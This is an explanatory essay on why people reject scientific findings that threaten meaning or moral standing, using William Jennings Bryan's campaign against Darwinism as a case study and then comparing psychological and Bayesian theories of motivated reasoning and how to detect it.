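# Rejecting scientific findings that threaten meaning or moral standing

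## What it means to reject a finding because of what it would imply

People sometimes doubt a scientific finding because they dislike what would follow from it. The finding may seem to leave life without a purpose, imply that they have done wrong, or take away something that set humans apart, so they demand stronger evidence than they would for a conclusion they did not mind. *Motivated Rejection of Science* (2016), an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, attributes most rejection of well-established findings to the threat they pose to people's core beliefs or worldview. This claim is hard to check, partly because few people say that they are rejecting a theory for its consequences, though the American politician William Jennings Bryan came close.

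### Bryan against Darwin

Bryan (1860–1925), a three-time presidential candidate and former secretary of state, spent much of his last five years trying to get Darwinism out of the public schools, but he had objected to the theory well before then. In *The Prince of Peace*, a lecture he began giving soon after he lost the election of 1900, he objected to it "until more conclusive proof is produced, because I fear we shall lose" the sense of God's presence in daily life. He told his listeners that he would not quarrel with them on the subject.

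Szasz (1975), in *William Jennings Bryan, Evolution, and the Fundamentalist-Modernist Controversy*, traces Bryan's campaign against evolution to the First World War. In 1915 a Baptist minister persuaded Bryan that German militarism came from following Darwinism to its logical conclusion. Benjamin Kidd's *The Science of Power* (1918) made the same argument, and a survey by the psychologist James Leuba seemed to show that college students were losing their faith. Bryan began attacking evolution in earnest in the spring of 1920. That autumn he spoke to about 4,500 people at the University of Michigan, and he later took the campaign to the legislatures of five southern and border states. In 1925 he joined the prosecution of John Scopes, a Tennessee teacher charged with teaching human evolution, and he died five days after the trial.

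The influences on that list all concern what belief in Darwinism does to people, rather than evidence such as fossils or embryos. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Bryan had changed his estimate of whether the theory was true. Someone who thinks a theory is false but harmless can reasonably leave it alone, then campaign against it once he comes to think it is dangerous. Bryan described himself this way. In *God and Evolution*, an article for the *New York Times*, Bryan (1922) granted that many groundless guesses do no harm and aren't worth worrying about, but he called Darwinism "harmful, as well as groundless".

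The palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn, who wrote a reply, thought Bryan's article abler and more convincing than anything a fundamentalist had yet published. Bryan argued from the evidence as he saw it, saying that nobody had found one species among millions that had changed into another. If someone could show that humans developed from beasts, he wrote, "we would have to accept it, regardless of its effect, for truth is truth". But where there was no proof, he thought people had a right to consider the effects of accepting the theory.

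### Two questions, and the leak between them

Whether a finding is true is a different question from what would follow if it were, and Bryan's rule looks like an attempt to keep the two questions separate. Whether humans share ancestors with apes does not depend on whether students who believe this stop praying.

Bryan (1922) repeatedly mixes the two questions in the longer version of his case, *In His Image*. He thought Darwin's theory implied that Christian charity, by sheltering the weak, damages the human race physically. He calls this "the first implication at which I revolted", and says the revulsion led him to review the doctrine and reject it entirely. Elsewhere in the chapter he asks, "Can such a barbarous doctrine be sound?" After describing how Darwin lost his religious belief, he offers "the confessed effect of the doctrine as a sufficient reason for rejecting it". He reissued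 the chapter on its own as *The Menace of Darwinism*.

Bryan could have defended "barbarous, therefore unsound" by starting from a belief, held on other grounds, that a loving God made the world. Given that belief, the cruelty of natural selection is some evidence that God did not use it, so the theory's moral quality bears on its truth. The remark about a "sufficient reason" is harder to defend, because Darwin's loss of faith is not evidence about where humans came from.

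Under the rule, every claim is also either proven or a guess, with nothing in between. Bryan took "hypothesis" to be a scientist's grand word for "guess". NCSE's *Bryan’s Quartet, Part 1*, an essay from an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, calls this a conspicuous error. Bryan cites the biologist T. H. Huxley as saying that Darwin's view was still unproven. In the same passage Huxley calls that view "in the highest degree probable", but Bryan used only the first point. If everything short of proof is a guess, and people may decide what to do with guesses by looking at their consequences, then they may treat much of science the same way.

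Two of the people Bryan wrote about kept the question of whether a claim was true separate from what it implied. Darwin thought that asylums, poor laws and vaccination harmed the human race by letting weaker people have children. He also thought that neglecting the helpless would be a present evil, so people must accept the harm. Whether or not his biology was right, he did not change it to suit his conscience. George Romanes, a younger biologist and ardent supporter of Darwin, gave up his faith under the influence of evolution and wrote that without God the universe "has lost its soul of loveliness". Late in life he moved back towards Christianity but still accepted evolution. Bryan presents him as a warning, but he is also a clear example of someone who kept believing a conclusion he found almost unbearable.

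### Motivated reasoning and motivated rejection

In *The Prince of Peace*, Bryan argues that calculation is a poor basis for morals and remarks that nobody knows how much of a decision comes from reason and how much from passion or selfish interest. He says courts recognise this when they keep a man with money at stake off the jury, however upright he may be.

The current term for what worried him is *motivated reasoning*, which means forming a belief partly because of what one wants to be true. One form of it is *motivated rejection*, in which a person doubts a finding more than their own standards of evidence warrant, because accepting it would be unwelcome.

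The test is whether people apply their own standards consistently, so disagreeing with the experts is not enough to fail it. Bryan asked evolutionists to produce a species in the act of changing, but he wrote of creation that he had "a right to assume, and I prefer to assume, a Designer". That looks like two standards. A defender would answer that Bryan took the Bible to be reliable testimony, for reasons that had nothing to do with Darwin, and so had support for creation that evolution lacked. Nothing Bryan published settles which description is right, and probably both are partly right.

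He made the same charge against the other side. He feared that some people had accepted Darwinism "in the hope of escaping from the miracle", and he thought it gave students an excuse to throw off the authority of God at the age when they wanted one. He may have been right about some of those students, but their motives were not evidence about whether humans and apes share an ancestor.

### What a finding can threaten

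A *threat to meaning* is the expectation that a finding, if true, would make life or the world less purposeful or less coherent. The standard example is the idea that nature has no purpose: variation and survival produced the species, and nobody intended that humans should appear. Darwinism, Bryan complained, "offers no reason for existence and presents no philosophy of life". The threat lies in the expectation, and expectations differ. Christians who held that God had used evolution as his method read the same biology and lost no purpose by it. (Bryan compared them to a traveller who has fallen half-way down a mountain and is clinging to a bush.)

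A *threat to moral standing* is the expectation that a finding would lower someone morally, and it has a personal and a human form. In the personal form, the finding would show that I or my group do harm. A father who smokes indoors faces this threat when he reads that smoke damages children's lungs. Bryan faced it when he read that the hospitals and charities his fellow believers took pride in were weakening the race.

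In the human form, people reject a finding because it would make our species less special than they had believed. Bryan complained that Darwin "robs man of the dignity conferred upon him by separate creation". By the 1920s some biologists had dropped direct descent from apes in favour of a common ancestor further back, but Bryan still objected to the kinship, writing that "cousin" ape was as objectionable as "grandpa" ape. Findings unrelated to ancestry can also make humans seem less special, such as evidence that an animal grieves or that a machine can do something people had thought only humans could do.

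Here, "moral standing" refers to how morally good a person, a group or humanity looks. Philosophers often use the phrase to mean being owed moral consideration. When they ask whether a fish has moral standing, they are asking whether its suffering counts. If fish do have moral standing in that sense, anglers may have to think worse of themselves, which threatens their moral standing in the sense used here.

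*Moral offence* is the judgement that a finding is harmful, unfair or wrong to assert. People can take offence at a finding that does not accuse them of anything. Someone may read that one ethnic group scores lower than another on a test and think it wrong to publish the result, even though he belongs to neither group and nobody has blamed him. Darwin's remarks on vaccination provoked both reactions in Bryan. They implied that charitable people like him did damage, which threatened his moral standing. They also struck him as brutal towards the sick, and a reader who had never given to charity could have felt that just as strongly. Reassuring people that they are not to blame might ease the threat, but there is no obvious reason why it should ease the offence.

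### Priors and likelihood ratios

Two terms from probability help in saying what it is to doubt a finding "more than the evidence warrants". A *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is no help either way. To update, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

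odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives a claim one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees evidence that is eight times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 8 to 4, or two chances in three. A second reader who started at odds of 1 to 400 ends at 1 to 50, about a 2% chance. Both gave the evidence the same weight, and they still disagree widely without either one engaging in wishful thinking.

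Much of Bryan's argument can easily be put in Bayesian terms. His objection that the Bible contains "not one syllable" in support of Darwin concerns his prior, and his answer to the resemblances between humans and other animals concerns the likelihood ratio. Bryan wrote that when we see houses of different sizes, we don't conclude that the large ones grew out of the small ones, since one architect could have planned them all. On that view, resemblance is about as probable under common design as under common descent, so the ratio is close to 1 and Darwin's chapters of comparative anatomy prove very little. Darwin had anticipated this argument. He wrote that if species had separate origins, our bodily structure would be "a mere snare to entrap our judgment", meaning that separate creation would not lead us to expect such resemblances. We can judge whose argument is stronger without knowing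 what either man hoped was true.

Wanting a claim to be true or false can change a person's prior probability for it, or their judgment of how strongly the evidence supports it. It can also change how probable the claim must look before they say they accept it. This last effect is easy to confuse with prudence, because high stakes are a good reason to want more proof before *acting*. William Jennings Bryan asked how anyone could assent to a string of assumptions at "such a tremendous risk of spiritual loss". On his premises, that risk is a reason for caution about what to teach children, but it is not a reason to think common descent less likely.

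### What is easily mistaken for motivated rejection

*Ignorance* is the simplest alternative explanation. People may reject a theory because nobody has explained it to them properly. Bryan's account of how legs evolved, in which an animal wriggling on its belly finds a use for a wart, suggests that he knew the theory mostly as a caricature. *Motivated Rejection of Science* plays down this explanation because general education and scientific literacy tend to widen the gap between political parties on such questions. But it also reports that specific knowledge of how a result comes about, such as how humans cause climate change, can increase acceptance, as we would expect if ignorance caused some of the rejection.

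*Distrust of the source* lowers the likelihood ratio. Leuba's survey also covered scientists, and Bryan concluded from it that more than half of the prominent ones in America had given up belief in a personal God. A churchgoer who decided that biologists were hostile to religion would give less weight to their agreement with one another. He might be wrong about biologists, but people make the same inference about any witness they think is biased. Distrust can also be motivated, if he looks for bias only in witnesses whose testimony he dislikes.

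*Opposition to a policy* may come from someone who fully accepts the finding. A person could believe that humans descend from earlier animals and still not want schools to teach it. In *Darwinism in the Public Schools*, Bryan (1923) called on state legislatures to remove the teaching of Darwin's theory, and some of his arguments would work just as well if the theory were true. One was that parents who pay a teacher's salary may decide what he teaches. Another was that people should avoid Darwinism because it leads many astray, just as they avoid smallpox because many die of it. That argument appeals to harm, which a true theory could also cause.

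Finally, *strategic public denial* means denying a finding in front of others for some advantage, whatever one privately believes. A politician may deny a finding he accepts because his voters reject it, and a member of a congregation may do the same to avoid arguments at home. Motivated rejection concerns private belief, but researchers mostly have to infer that from what people say, and people may answer a questionnaire to show loyalty to a group as well as to give an opinion. Bryan had something to gain by speaking out, since, as Szasz notes, the crusade put him back on the front pages after years out of the news. But he had been voicing the same doubt in *The Prince of Peace* since long before it could bring him that attention, so he probably meant it.

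## Theories of how an unwelcome implication affects the judgement of evidence

Bryan suspected that passion and self-interest sway people's decisions, but he had no theory of how a wish could affect someone's assessment of fossils or statistics. Since the 1950s psychologists have proposed several theories, and economists have added one. The theories differ on what triggers the process, and so on which findings people will resist.

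### Discomfort at inconsistency

The American psychologist Leon Festinger published his theory of *cognitive dissonance* in 1957. He called two beliefs dissonant if, considered alone, the opposite of one would follow from the other. The usual example is "I smoke" and "smoking is bad for me." Holding both is uncomfortable, and people are driven to relieve the discomfort much as they are driven to eat when hungry. A smoker can quit, stop believing that smoking is harmful, or adopt beliefs that support smoking, such as criticisms of the medical research. The discomfort grows with the importance of the beliefs and with the share of related beliefs that clash.

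In the original theory of cognitive dissonance, inconsistency itself causes dissonance, and moral or existential threats have no special status. A finding that makes life look pointless would produce dissonance in someone who thinks life has a point, just as a report on the harms of tobacco does in a smoker.

Psychologists have mostly tested dissonance theory by getting people to argue against their own opinions, a method called *induced compliance*. Students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. The students who feel free to refuse have no excuse for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and shift their opinion further towards the essay.

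By 1990 such experiments had persuaded most researchers to narrow the theory. Kunda's (1990) influential review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, concluded that a clash between two beliefs is not enough to make people change their attitudes. They seemed to change them only when they had freely done something with foreseeable bad consequences, and the effect went away if they had another way to feel good about themselves. On this reading, they were bothered by the thought that they had been foolish or bad.

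If that is right, removing the choice should prevent the attitude change. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Their design followed a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each group and reported a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. They found no significant difference between people who had a choice about writing against their own view and people who had little choice, but they did find a difference between people who wrote against their own view and people who wrote a neutral essay.

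This is hard to reconcile with the narrower theory, in which choice should matter. It is easier to reconcile with Festinger's original version, in which the clash alone should be enough. But people who have to think up arguments for a policy may persuade themselves without any discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues doubt that the method provides robust evidence for dissonance.

### Wanting a conclusion and needing a reason for it

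Kunda's theory starts from a person's goals, whereas Festinger's starts from inconsistency. A person with an *accuracy goal* wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a *directional goal* wants a particular answer. Any wish about the outcome can create a directional goal. The person then searches memory for beliefs and rules of inference that would support the answer they want, and may combine them into new beliefs. They draw the conclusion only if they can put together a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Their reasoning feels objective to them because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

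Her own experiments on caffeine illustrate this. In one, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such gap, and women showed it only when the article described the risks as serious. In another, people read a detailed account of a study linking caffeine to the progress of a disease. Those with a reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones, but gave the strong parts less credit than other readers did.

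People's wishes can sway their judgement only as far as they can justify the conclusion. Kunda points to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read research on whether it deters crime. After reading a single study, both sides moved towards its conclusion, even when it contradicted their view. Once the experimenters gave them a list of criticisms, they resisted unwelcome research.

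It would count against this account if people dismissed strong unwelcome evidence as easily as weak unwelcome evidence, because needing a justification would then make no difference to what they rejected. In the results above, strong evidence was harder to dismiss. The account's claim about memory has less support. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, report that a meta-analysis found people remembered congenial information better, but the effect was small and varied a lot between studies, and newer work suggests that selective memory often plays no prominent role. Even this may not count against the theory, because someone may remember an unwelcome fact very well in order to argue with it, so researchers can interpret both good and bad memory as signs of motivation. How people evaluate evidence is a better test because it could more easily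 show the theory to be wrong.

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez proposed a simpler idea, that people think harder about results they dislike and stop early when they like the result. *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, a post on the blog Decision Science News, quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of their experiments. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The experimenters told some participants that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The people for whom green meant good news stared at it much longer before they accepted the result. In a second experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards containing mostly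 damning information, and could stop when they had decided. Those who liked the student turned over more cards than those who disliked him.

Kunda's theory is that people may judge a threatening finding by different rules from those they would apply to a welcome one, while Ditto and Lopez's is that they may apply the same rules but examine the evidence for longer. This difference matters when judging the critics of an unwelcome study, because people who look harder are more likely to find real flaws. Their mistake may be that they accepted some other study, which they liked, with too little scrutiny.

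Ditto and Lopez's theory implies that people spend longer on unwelcome results than on welcome ones. Finding this difference wouldn't prove the theory, because unwelcome results are often also surprising. Edwards and Smith (1996) say it is widely accepted that people's prior beliefs affect how closely they scrutinise an argument, and someone who feels well has a decent reason to doubt a paper test strip that indicates disease.

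### Fear of death and loyalty to a group

None of this settles which conclusions people will want. Two theories are more specific.

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed *terror management theory* in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. The theory holds that people control their fear of death by believing in a shared picture of the world and feeling that they live up to its standards. A religion may promise them an afterlife, while a nation or a body of knowledge lets them feel part of something that will outlast them. A finding that undermines the picture weakens this protection, and a reminder of death makes people need it more. The theory predicts that in both cases they will defend the picture, for instance by judging evidence against it more harshly.

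According to this theory, evolution is especially threatening because it conflicts with a worldview that promises survival and also implies that people are animals, which die. The theory would be in doubt if reminders of death affected people's judgements no more than reminders of something else unpleasant, such as dental pain, or if findings that undermined people's worldview did not bring death to mind.

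The theory of *identity-protective cognition*, associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, holds that when a position on a factual question has come to signal membership in a group, people credit the evidence that fits their group's position and find fault with the rest. They can resist a finding that is not frightening and implies no wrongdoing if accepting it would look like joining the other side.

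In *Key Insight*, a page from his Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan argues that it is rational for individuals to judge evidence in ways that keep them in line with their group. Being wrong about a question like climate change does an ordinary person effectively no harm, while falling out with friends and neighbours can do considerable harm. If people are protecting their place in a group, those who are good at handling evidence should do it more effectively, and opposing groups should be furthest apart among their most capable members. One of the project's studies did find that polarisation over climate change increased with science comprehension.

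Evidence that the most capable people disagree least would count against the theory, and the research is divided. Hutmacher and colleagues cite some studies in which people who were better at scientific reasoning showed less motivated reasoning, and others in which people used their ability to rationalise what they already thought. Unlike terror management theory, this theory also implies that a finding on which no group has taken sides should meet no resistance of this kind, however bleak it is.

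### The meaning maintenance model

A third group of psychologists, Steven Heine, Travis Proulx and Kathleen Vohs, proposed in 2006 that fear of death and threats to the self are special cases of threats to meaning. In their *meaning maintenance model*, meaning is a web of expected associations about what goes with what, how the world works and how one fits into it. When an experience violates an expectation that people are committed to, they feel unpleasant arousal and try to regain their sense of understanding, which they may do without learning anything true about what upset them.

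In *Meaning maintenance drives science rejection*, Zarzeczna and Proulx (2026) apply the model to science. They think people use science, like religion and political ideology, as a framework for making sense of the world. Science can upset a person's sense of meaning in two ways, and they propose a different response to each.

A scientific finding can clash with a framework the person is already committed to. The person then responds by *assimilation*, keeping the framework and discounting the science. Zarzeczna and Proulx think that people usually do this by reclassifying the particular claim as unscientific or illegitimate, without turning against science as a whole. Someone who believes in separate creation may dismiss the claim that humans descend from earlier animals as speculation, but still take antibiotics. The review also describes free-market conservatives who doubt climate change,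 and people who trust in an inner, spiritual way of knowing and are sceptical of vaccines.

Science can also leave a person without an answer they want, such as why they exist, even if it contradicts nothing they believe. They then turn to a framework that does offer an answer, such as God, fate or nature. This is called *fluid compensation*. "Fluid" refers to the assumption that any framework a person is committed to can stand in for another, because they want the feeling of understanding.

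Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley published the main experiment behind this second idea in 2009. According to Zarzeczna and Proulx, when the experimenters presented scientific theories of the origin of the universe as strong explanations, people's automatic reactions to science became more positive and their reactions to God more negative. The reverse happened when people saw God as a strong explanation. This suggests that people treat science and God as competing explanations. But if two explanations do compete, it is reasonable to think less of one when the other does well, whatever one would like to be true. The experiment also measured how positively people reacted to science in general, and someone can come to like science less without doubting any particular finding.

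Fluid compensation can happen without anyone rejecting a scientific finding. A student might accept everything in a lecture on evolution, find no reason for existence in it, and start going to church. Science has become less important to her, but she hasn't doubted any finding, so this is not motivated rejection. George Romanes seems to have done much the same. Assimilation is the part of the model that involves disbelieving something.

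The paper reviews evidence and proposes a model but reports no new test, and while some links in its argument have support, others are still guesses. Zarzeczna and Proulx cite evidence that reminders of scientific materialism, the view that everything is physical, made non-believers feel that their existence mattered less. They leave it to future research whether those people then think worse of science. The model also implies that messages presenting a finding as compatible with the reader's ideology work by calming the arousal, but they leave this open too. If people discounted findings that clashed with their frameworks just as much when they felt no arousal, the model's proposed mechanism would be wrong. Fluid compensation would be in doubt if only a closely related belief could make up for what people had lost.

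The review's evidence that science provides comfort is also mixed. Belief in science seems to give committed secular people some of the relief from stress and fear of death that religion gives others, although Zarzeczna and Proulx note a conflicting result. In religious surroundings, stronger belief in science is associated with less meaning in life, even among scientists.

### Attitude roots

Zarzeczna and Proulx draw on a model that Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding published in 2017 for their account of assimilation. The model distinguishes the *surface attitude*, such as "vaccines are unsafe", from the *attitude roots* that sustain it. In Zarzeczna and Proulx's summary, the roots are ideologies, vested interests, anxieties and phobias, identity, and a tendency to see conspiracies. Rejection begins when a finding seems incompatible with a root. The person then defends the surface attitude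 with whatever arguments are available. For example, a man who is terrified of needles may argue about clinical trials. Answering such arguments changes little because the attitude never depended on them.

Hornsey and Fielding recommend "jiu jitsu persuasion", which means fitting a message to the underlying fears or beliefs that lead a person to reject the science. For example, a campaigner talking to a religious conservative would present climate policy as care for God's creation and not mention the failings of capitalism.

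There would be less need to posit roots if explanation alone regularly changed people's minds. Hutmacher and colleagues report that it sometimes does, particularly when people learn that scientists clearly agree, but that supplying more information often has limited effects. Another of their reservations is that a root that describes a group can be a poor guide to one of its members, since some conservatives strongly favour climate policy. They also point out that the link between root and surface depends on where people live, because attitudes to gun control follow party lines in the United States but are much less divisive in many other countries, and that different ideologies predict the rejection of different sciences.

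The model is closer to a list of possible causes than to a mechanism. It includes so many roots that researchers can usually find one to fit any opinion after the fact, which explains very little. A fair test would measure people's roots first and then predict which findings each person will reject.

### Beliefs that carry their own utility

In standard economics, a belief is valuable because it helps a person make choices, and a false belief is less useful for this. In Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's account, a belief can also be valuable because it is pleasant to hold or keeps a person motivated. An athlete who slightly overrates her ability, for example, may train harder. But if she overrates it a lot, as Hutmacher and colleagues point out in discussing this work, any attempt to show off her talent will quickly prove her wrong.

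A toy model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is only an illustration and is much simpler than anything Bénabou and Tirole use. Let *p* be the probability that the evidence supports for some unwelcome claim, and let *b* be the probability that the person ends up giving it. Being wrong costs *a*(*b* − *p*)², where *a* measures how much errors hurt this person. Believing the claim is unpleasant, and that costs *cb*. The person picks *b* to make the total as small as possible:

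total cost = *a*(*b* − *p*)² + *cb*

The minimum is where the slope with respect to *b* is zero:

2*a*(*b* − *p*) + *c* = 0, so *b* = *p* − *c*/(2*a*)

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 and *c* is 0.4. If *a* is 1, the person believes 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. This shifts the odds from 3 to 2 in favour of the claim to 3 to 2 against, the same effect as further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4/9. If *a* is 4, the person believes 0.55, which is only slightly distorted. If *a* falls to one third, the believed probability *b* reaches zero.

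This theory predicts less distortion when being wrong would do more harm to the person holding the belief. The harm to that person may be tiny even when the same mistake is very damaging for everyone together. A family deciding whether to leave before a flood has a high *a*. Somebody with an opinion about the origin of species has a very low one, and Kahan likewise argues that persisting in such an error has little effect on the person. So people should be least accurate on large public questions, where one person's opinion makes almost no difference to what happens.

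This theory would be less plausible if raising the stakes for accuracy had no effect. Hutmacher and colleagues report that rewards for accuracy, and even prompts to be accurate, can reduce motivated reasoning to some degree. Their finding fits the theory, although payments may also work simply by discouraging people from publicly denying findings for strategic reasons.

The toy model gets at least two things wrong. First, it subtracts the same amount whether the evidence supports 0.6 or 0.95, while motivated reasoning seems to be most common when the evidence is ambiguous. Increasing *a* as the evidence gets clearer could repair this, on the grounds that an obvious error is harder to tolerate. Second, the person in the model knows *p* and chooses to believe something else, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that.

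*Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests a way round this second problem. Brains learn to repeat actions that turned out well and avoid those that turned out badly. Vision can't work like this, or people hurt by a lion would learn not to see lions. But turning one's head to check whether a yellow blob is a lion is an action, and so is opening a letter about unpaid taxes. If checking keeps leading to misery, a person may learn not to check, without ever deciding to believe anything false. The post offers this as speculation, but it is consistent with a proposal, discussed by Hutmacher and colleagues, that people can't control how they update on evidence they have already taken in, and that bias enters earlier, while they are selecting and weighing it.

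### Does the content of the threat matter?

The largest disagreement is over whether it matters what a finding threatens. Zarzeczna and Proulx hold that all violations of committed expectations produce equivalent unpleasant arousal. Kunda thinks that describing every case as inconsistency hides the cause, which is that people want some conclusions and not others. In terror management theory, the threat that matters concerns death, and for Kahan it concerns a person's standing in a group.

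Most studies can't distinguish theories based on inconsistency from theories based on wishes, because the findings that people dislike are usually also the ones they didn't expect. Findings that are welcome but unexpected, or unwelcome but expected, are more informative. For example, a man who has been certain for years that he will die of the disease that killed his father may get a test result showing that he does not carry the gene. This violates an expectation around which he has built his life. If any violated expectation prompts resistance, he should feel some pull to discount the result. If wishes are what matter, he should accept it at once, and Ditto and Lopez would expect him to stop examining it sooner than someone who got bad news. A woman who has always thought the universe indifferent to her may instead read a finding that supports this. She doesn't like it, but it fits everything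 she believes. Theories based on wishes predict that she will resist the finding, whereas theories based on inconsistency do not.

The theories also differ on what would help people accept unwelcome findings. If one framework can substitute for another, reminding a religious reader of his love for his country might make evolution easier for him to accept. On Kahan's account, the reminder should have no effect unless accepting evolution also stopped looking like disloyalty to his religious group.

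Theories that attribute bias to inconsistency differ less than they seem to from theories that attribute it to the content of a finding. Festinger made dissonance depend on how important the beliefs are, and the meaning maintenance model concerns expectations to which people are *committed*, so both allow a surprising fact about God to affect people differently from one about beetles. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, go further and explain motivated reasoning, emotional reasoning and several other biases by a single process that makes a person's whole network of ideas cohere. Bias appears when some part of the network has too much weight. A strong wish could be such a part, so the content of a finding could still matter through the weight of the wish it threatens. This makes the theory hard to refute unless somebody measures the weights in advance.

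Moral offence is harder for the more specific theories to explain. A reader offended by a comparison of ethnic groups may feel no fear of death and have no trouble making sense of the result. Kunda's account easily explains his reaction, since it applies to any wish. Kahan's applies only if the reader's own group has taken a position on the matter, and terror management theory applies only if the result undermines the worldview that protects him.

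## How motivated rejection can be told apart from honest disagreement

To test any of these theories, researchers need to know how someone with no wish for the finding to be false would have judged the same evidence. This is hard because people who already thought the finding unlikely, or who distrust its source, can end up with exactly the same belief as people who want it to be false.

### Three parents and a study

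Suppose a study reports that burning scented candles at home gives children asthma. With the same numbers as in the earlier example, a prior of 20% and a likelihood ratio of 8, a reader should end at 67%. Three parents read the study, and all end at 33%, or odds of 1 to 2.

Ruth burns candles every evening and has a son with asthma. She also started at 20%, but she can't bear the result, so she treats it as only two times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Her odds go from 1/4 to 1/4 × 2 = 1/2.

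Tom owns no candles and has no strong feelings about them. He just thought the idea was far-fetched and gave it one chance in 17, or odds of 1 to 16. He gives the study its full weight, which multiplies his odds by 8 and brings them to 1 to 2.

Joan has no candles either and started at 20%, but she has doubts about the laboratory. She gives the study a 4/7 chance of being informative, in which case it would report harm 80% of the time if candles cause asthma and 10% of the time if they don't. Otherwise she expects the laboratory to report harm 80% of the time whatever the truth, because alarming results get attention. For her, the probability of this result is:

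if candles cause asthma: 4/7 × 0.8 + 3/7 × 0.8 = 0.8

if they do not: 4/7 × 0.1 + 3/7 × 0.8 = 0.4

The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, the same as Ruth's. Only Ruth is engaging in motivated rejection, but a survey of the three parents' current beliefs could not identify her. Asking them before they read the study would identify Tom, who would have said about 6%, but it would not distinguish Ruth from Joan.

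A researcher might try to tell the two apart with a *matched-materials design*, in which groups read the same study with only its conclusion changed. If the study had found candles harmless, Ruth would have been relieved and given it full weight, as 4.5 to 1 evidence that candles are harmless. Joan would have counted it as 3 to 1. So Joan, like Ruth, discounts the alarming result much more than the reassuring one, but she has nothing to lose from either and does it because she thinks the laboratory was likely to report harm anyway. After reading the reassuring version, Ruth would put the chance of harm at about 5% and Joan at about 8%, and only a large, careful experiment would detect that difference.

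### Little's equivalence result

In some cases, no amount of data on how beliefs change can distinguish motivated rejection from honest disagreement. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) proves that, in one natural model, anyone with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with no such motive and a different prior who would hold identical beliefs after seeing any piece of evidence.

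Like the toy model in the previous section, this one trades accuracy against the pleasure of a belief, but here the cost of inaccuracy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best compromise, as Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, sets out, is to multiply the unbiased probability of each possibility by *e*^*v*, where *v* is how much the person likes believing it, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a claim that is either true or false, this gives:

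motivated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × *e*^(*v*(true) − *v*(false))

Suppose Ruth had dreaded this news about candles for years, strongly enough to make the last term 1/4. After the study her odds would be 1/4 × 8 × 1/4 = 1/2. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, we can apply the last term to her prior instead, which makes it 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, the same as Tom's. If a researcher had asked her before the study, she would have given the same answer as Tom, and she would go on agreeing with him after every later study.

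Little notes that the wish takes the place in this formula that the likelihood has in Bayes' rule, so it works like evidence that only Ruth has seen. *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023) derives nearly the same result from a different starting point. If a person ends up with the same beliefs whether they distort them before or after learning from a signal, the distortion typically has to weight each possibility by a fixed amount, as if the person had received a private signal.

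Little concludes that comparing how people with different party loyalties or prior beliefs respond to information has "no diagnostic value" for detecting motivated reasoning, even when researchers follow people over time.

The result holds only if the motive attaches to the claim itself and keeps the same strength throughout. Ruth in the original example doesn't meet this condition, because her wish had no effect until she read the study. The penalty for inaccuracy must also take the right form, and the equivalence fails under the squared errors used in the toy model. Someone whose wish lowers every estimate by 0.2 would start at zero instead of 0.2 and move to 0.47 after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, but a Bayesian who starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence.

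A motive that only lowers the prior is also less worrying, because enough evidence can overcome it. Two more studies like the first would raise Ruth and Tom's confidence from 33% to 97%. Little and Nunnari (2025) make the same point in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, drawing on a formal treatment that Little published in 2025. They say this kind of motive is nearly impossible to detect by any design, but that people who have it will eventually agree if they get enough information. The damaging motives make people ignore or discount new evidence, and those motives should be detectable.

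### What the older experiments leave open

Druckman and McGrath (2019) applied this criticism to climate change in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, two years before Little's preprint. Democrats in the United States are much more likely than Republicans to believe that humans are the main cause of climate change, and many researchers attribute the gap to motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath reply that the evidence fits equally well with people who want accurate beliefs but differ in what they find credible. They don't claim that motivated reasoning is rare, only that the studies can't distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters in practice because someone like Joan might accept the same result from a laboratory she trusted, while Ruth might still reject it.

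Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a related problem in 2020. Experimenters often assign people at random to read a conclusion that suits their party or one that doesn't. A conclusion that suits someone's party usually also fits what they already believed, so a difference in how people respond may not be due to motive. Party and prior beliefs don't always match, though. *Reasoning about climate change* reports correlations of only 0.34 and 0.44 between party and prior beliefs about the climate, and most Republicans in its samples believed in human-caused climate change.

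Kunda's caffeine experiment has a milder version of this problem. A woman who has drunk coffee for years without falling ill has some evidence that it isn't very dangerous to women, while a man who drinks as much doesn't have that evidence from his own experience. So the women who consumed a lot of caffeine may have doubted the article because of their own good health, not because they disliked its conclusion.

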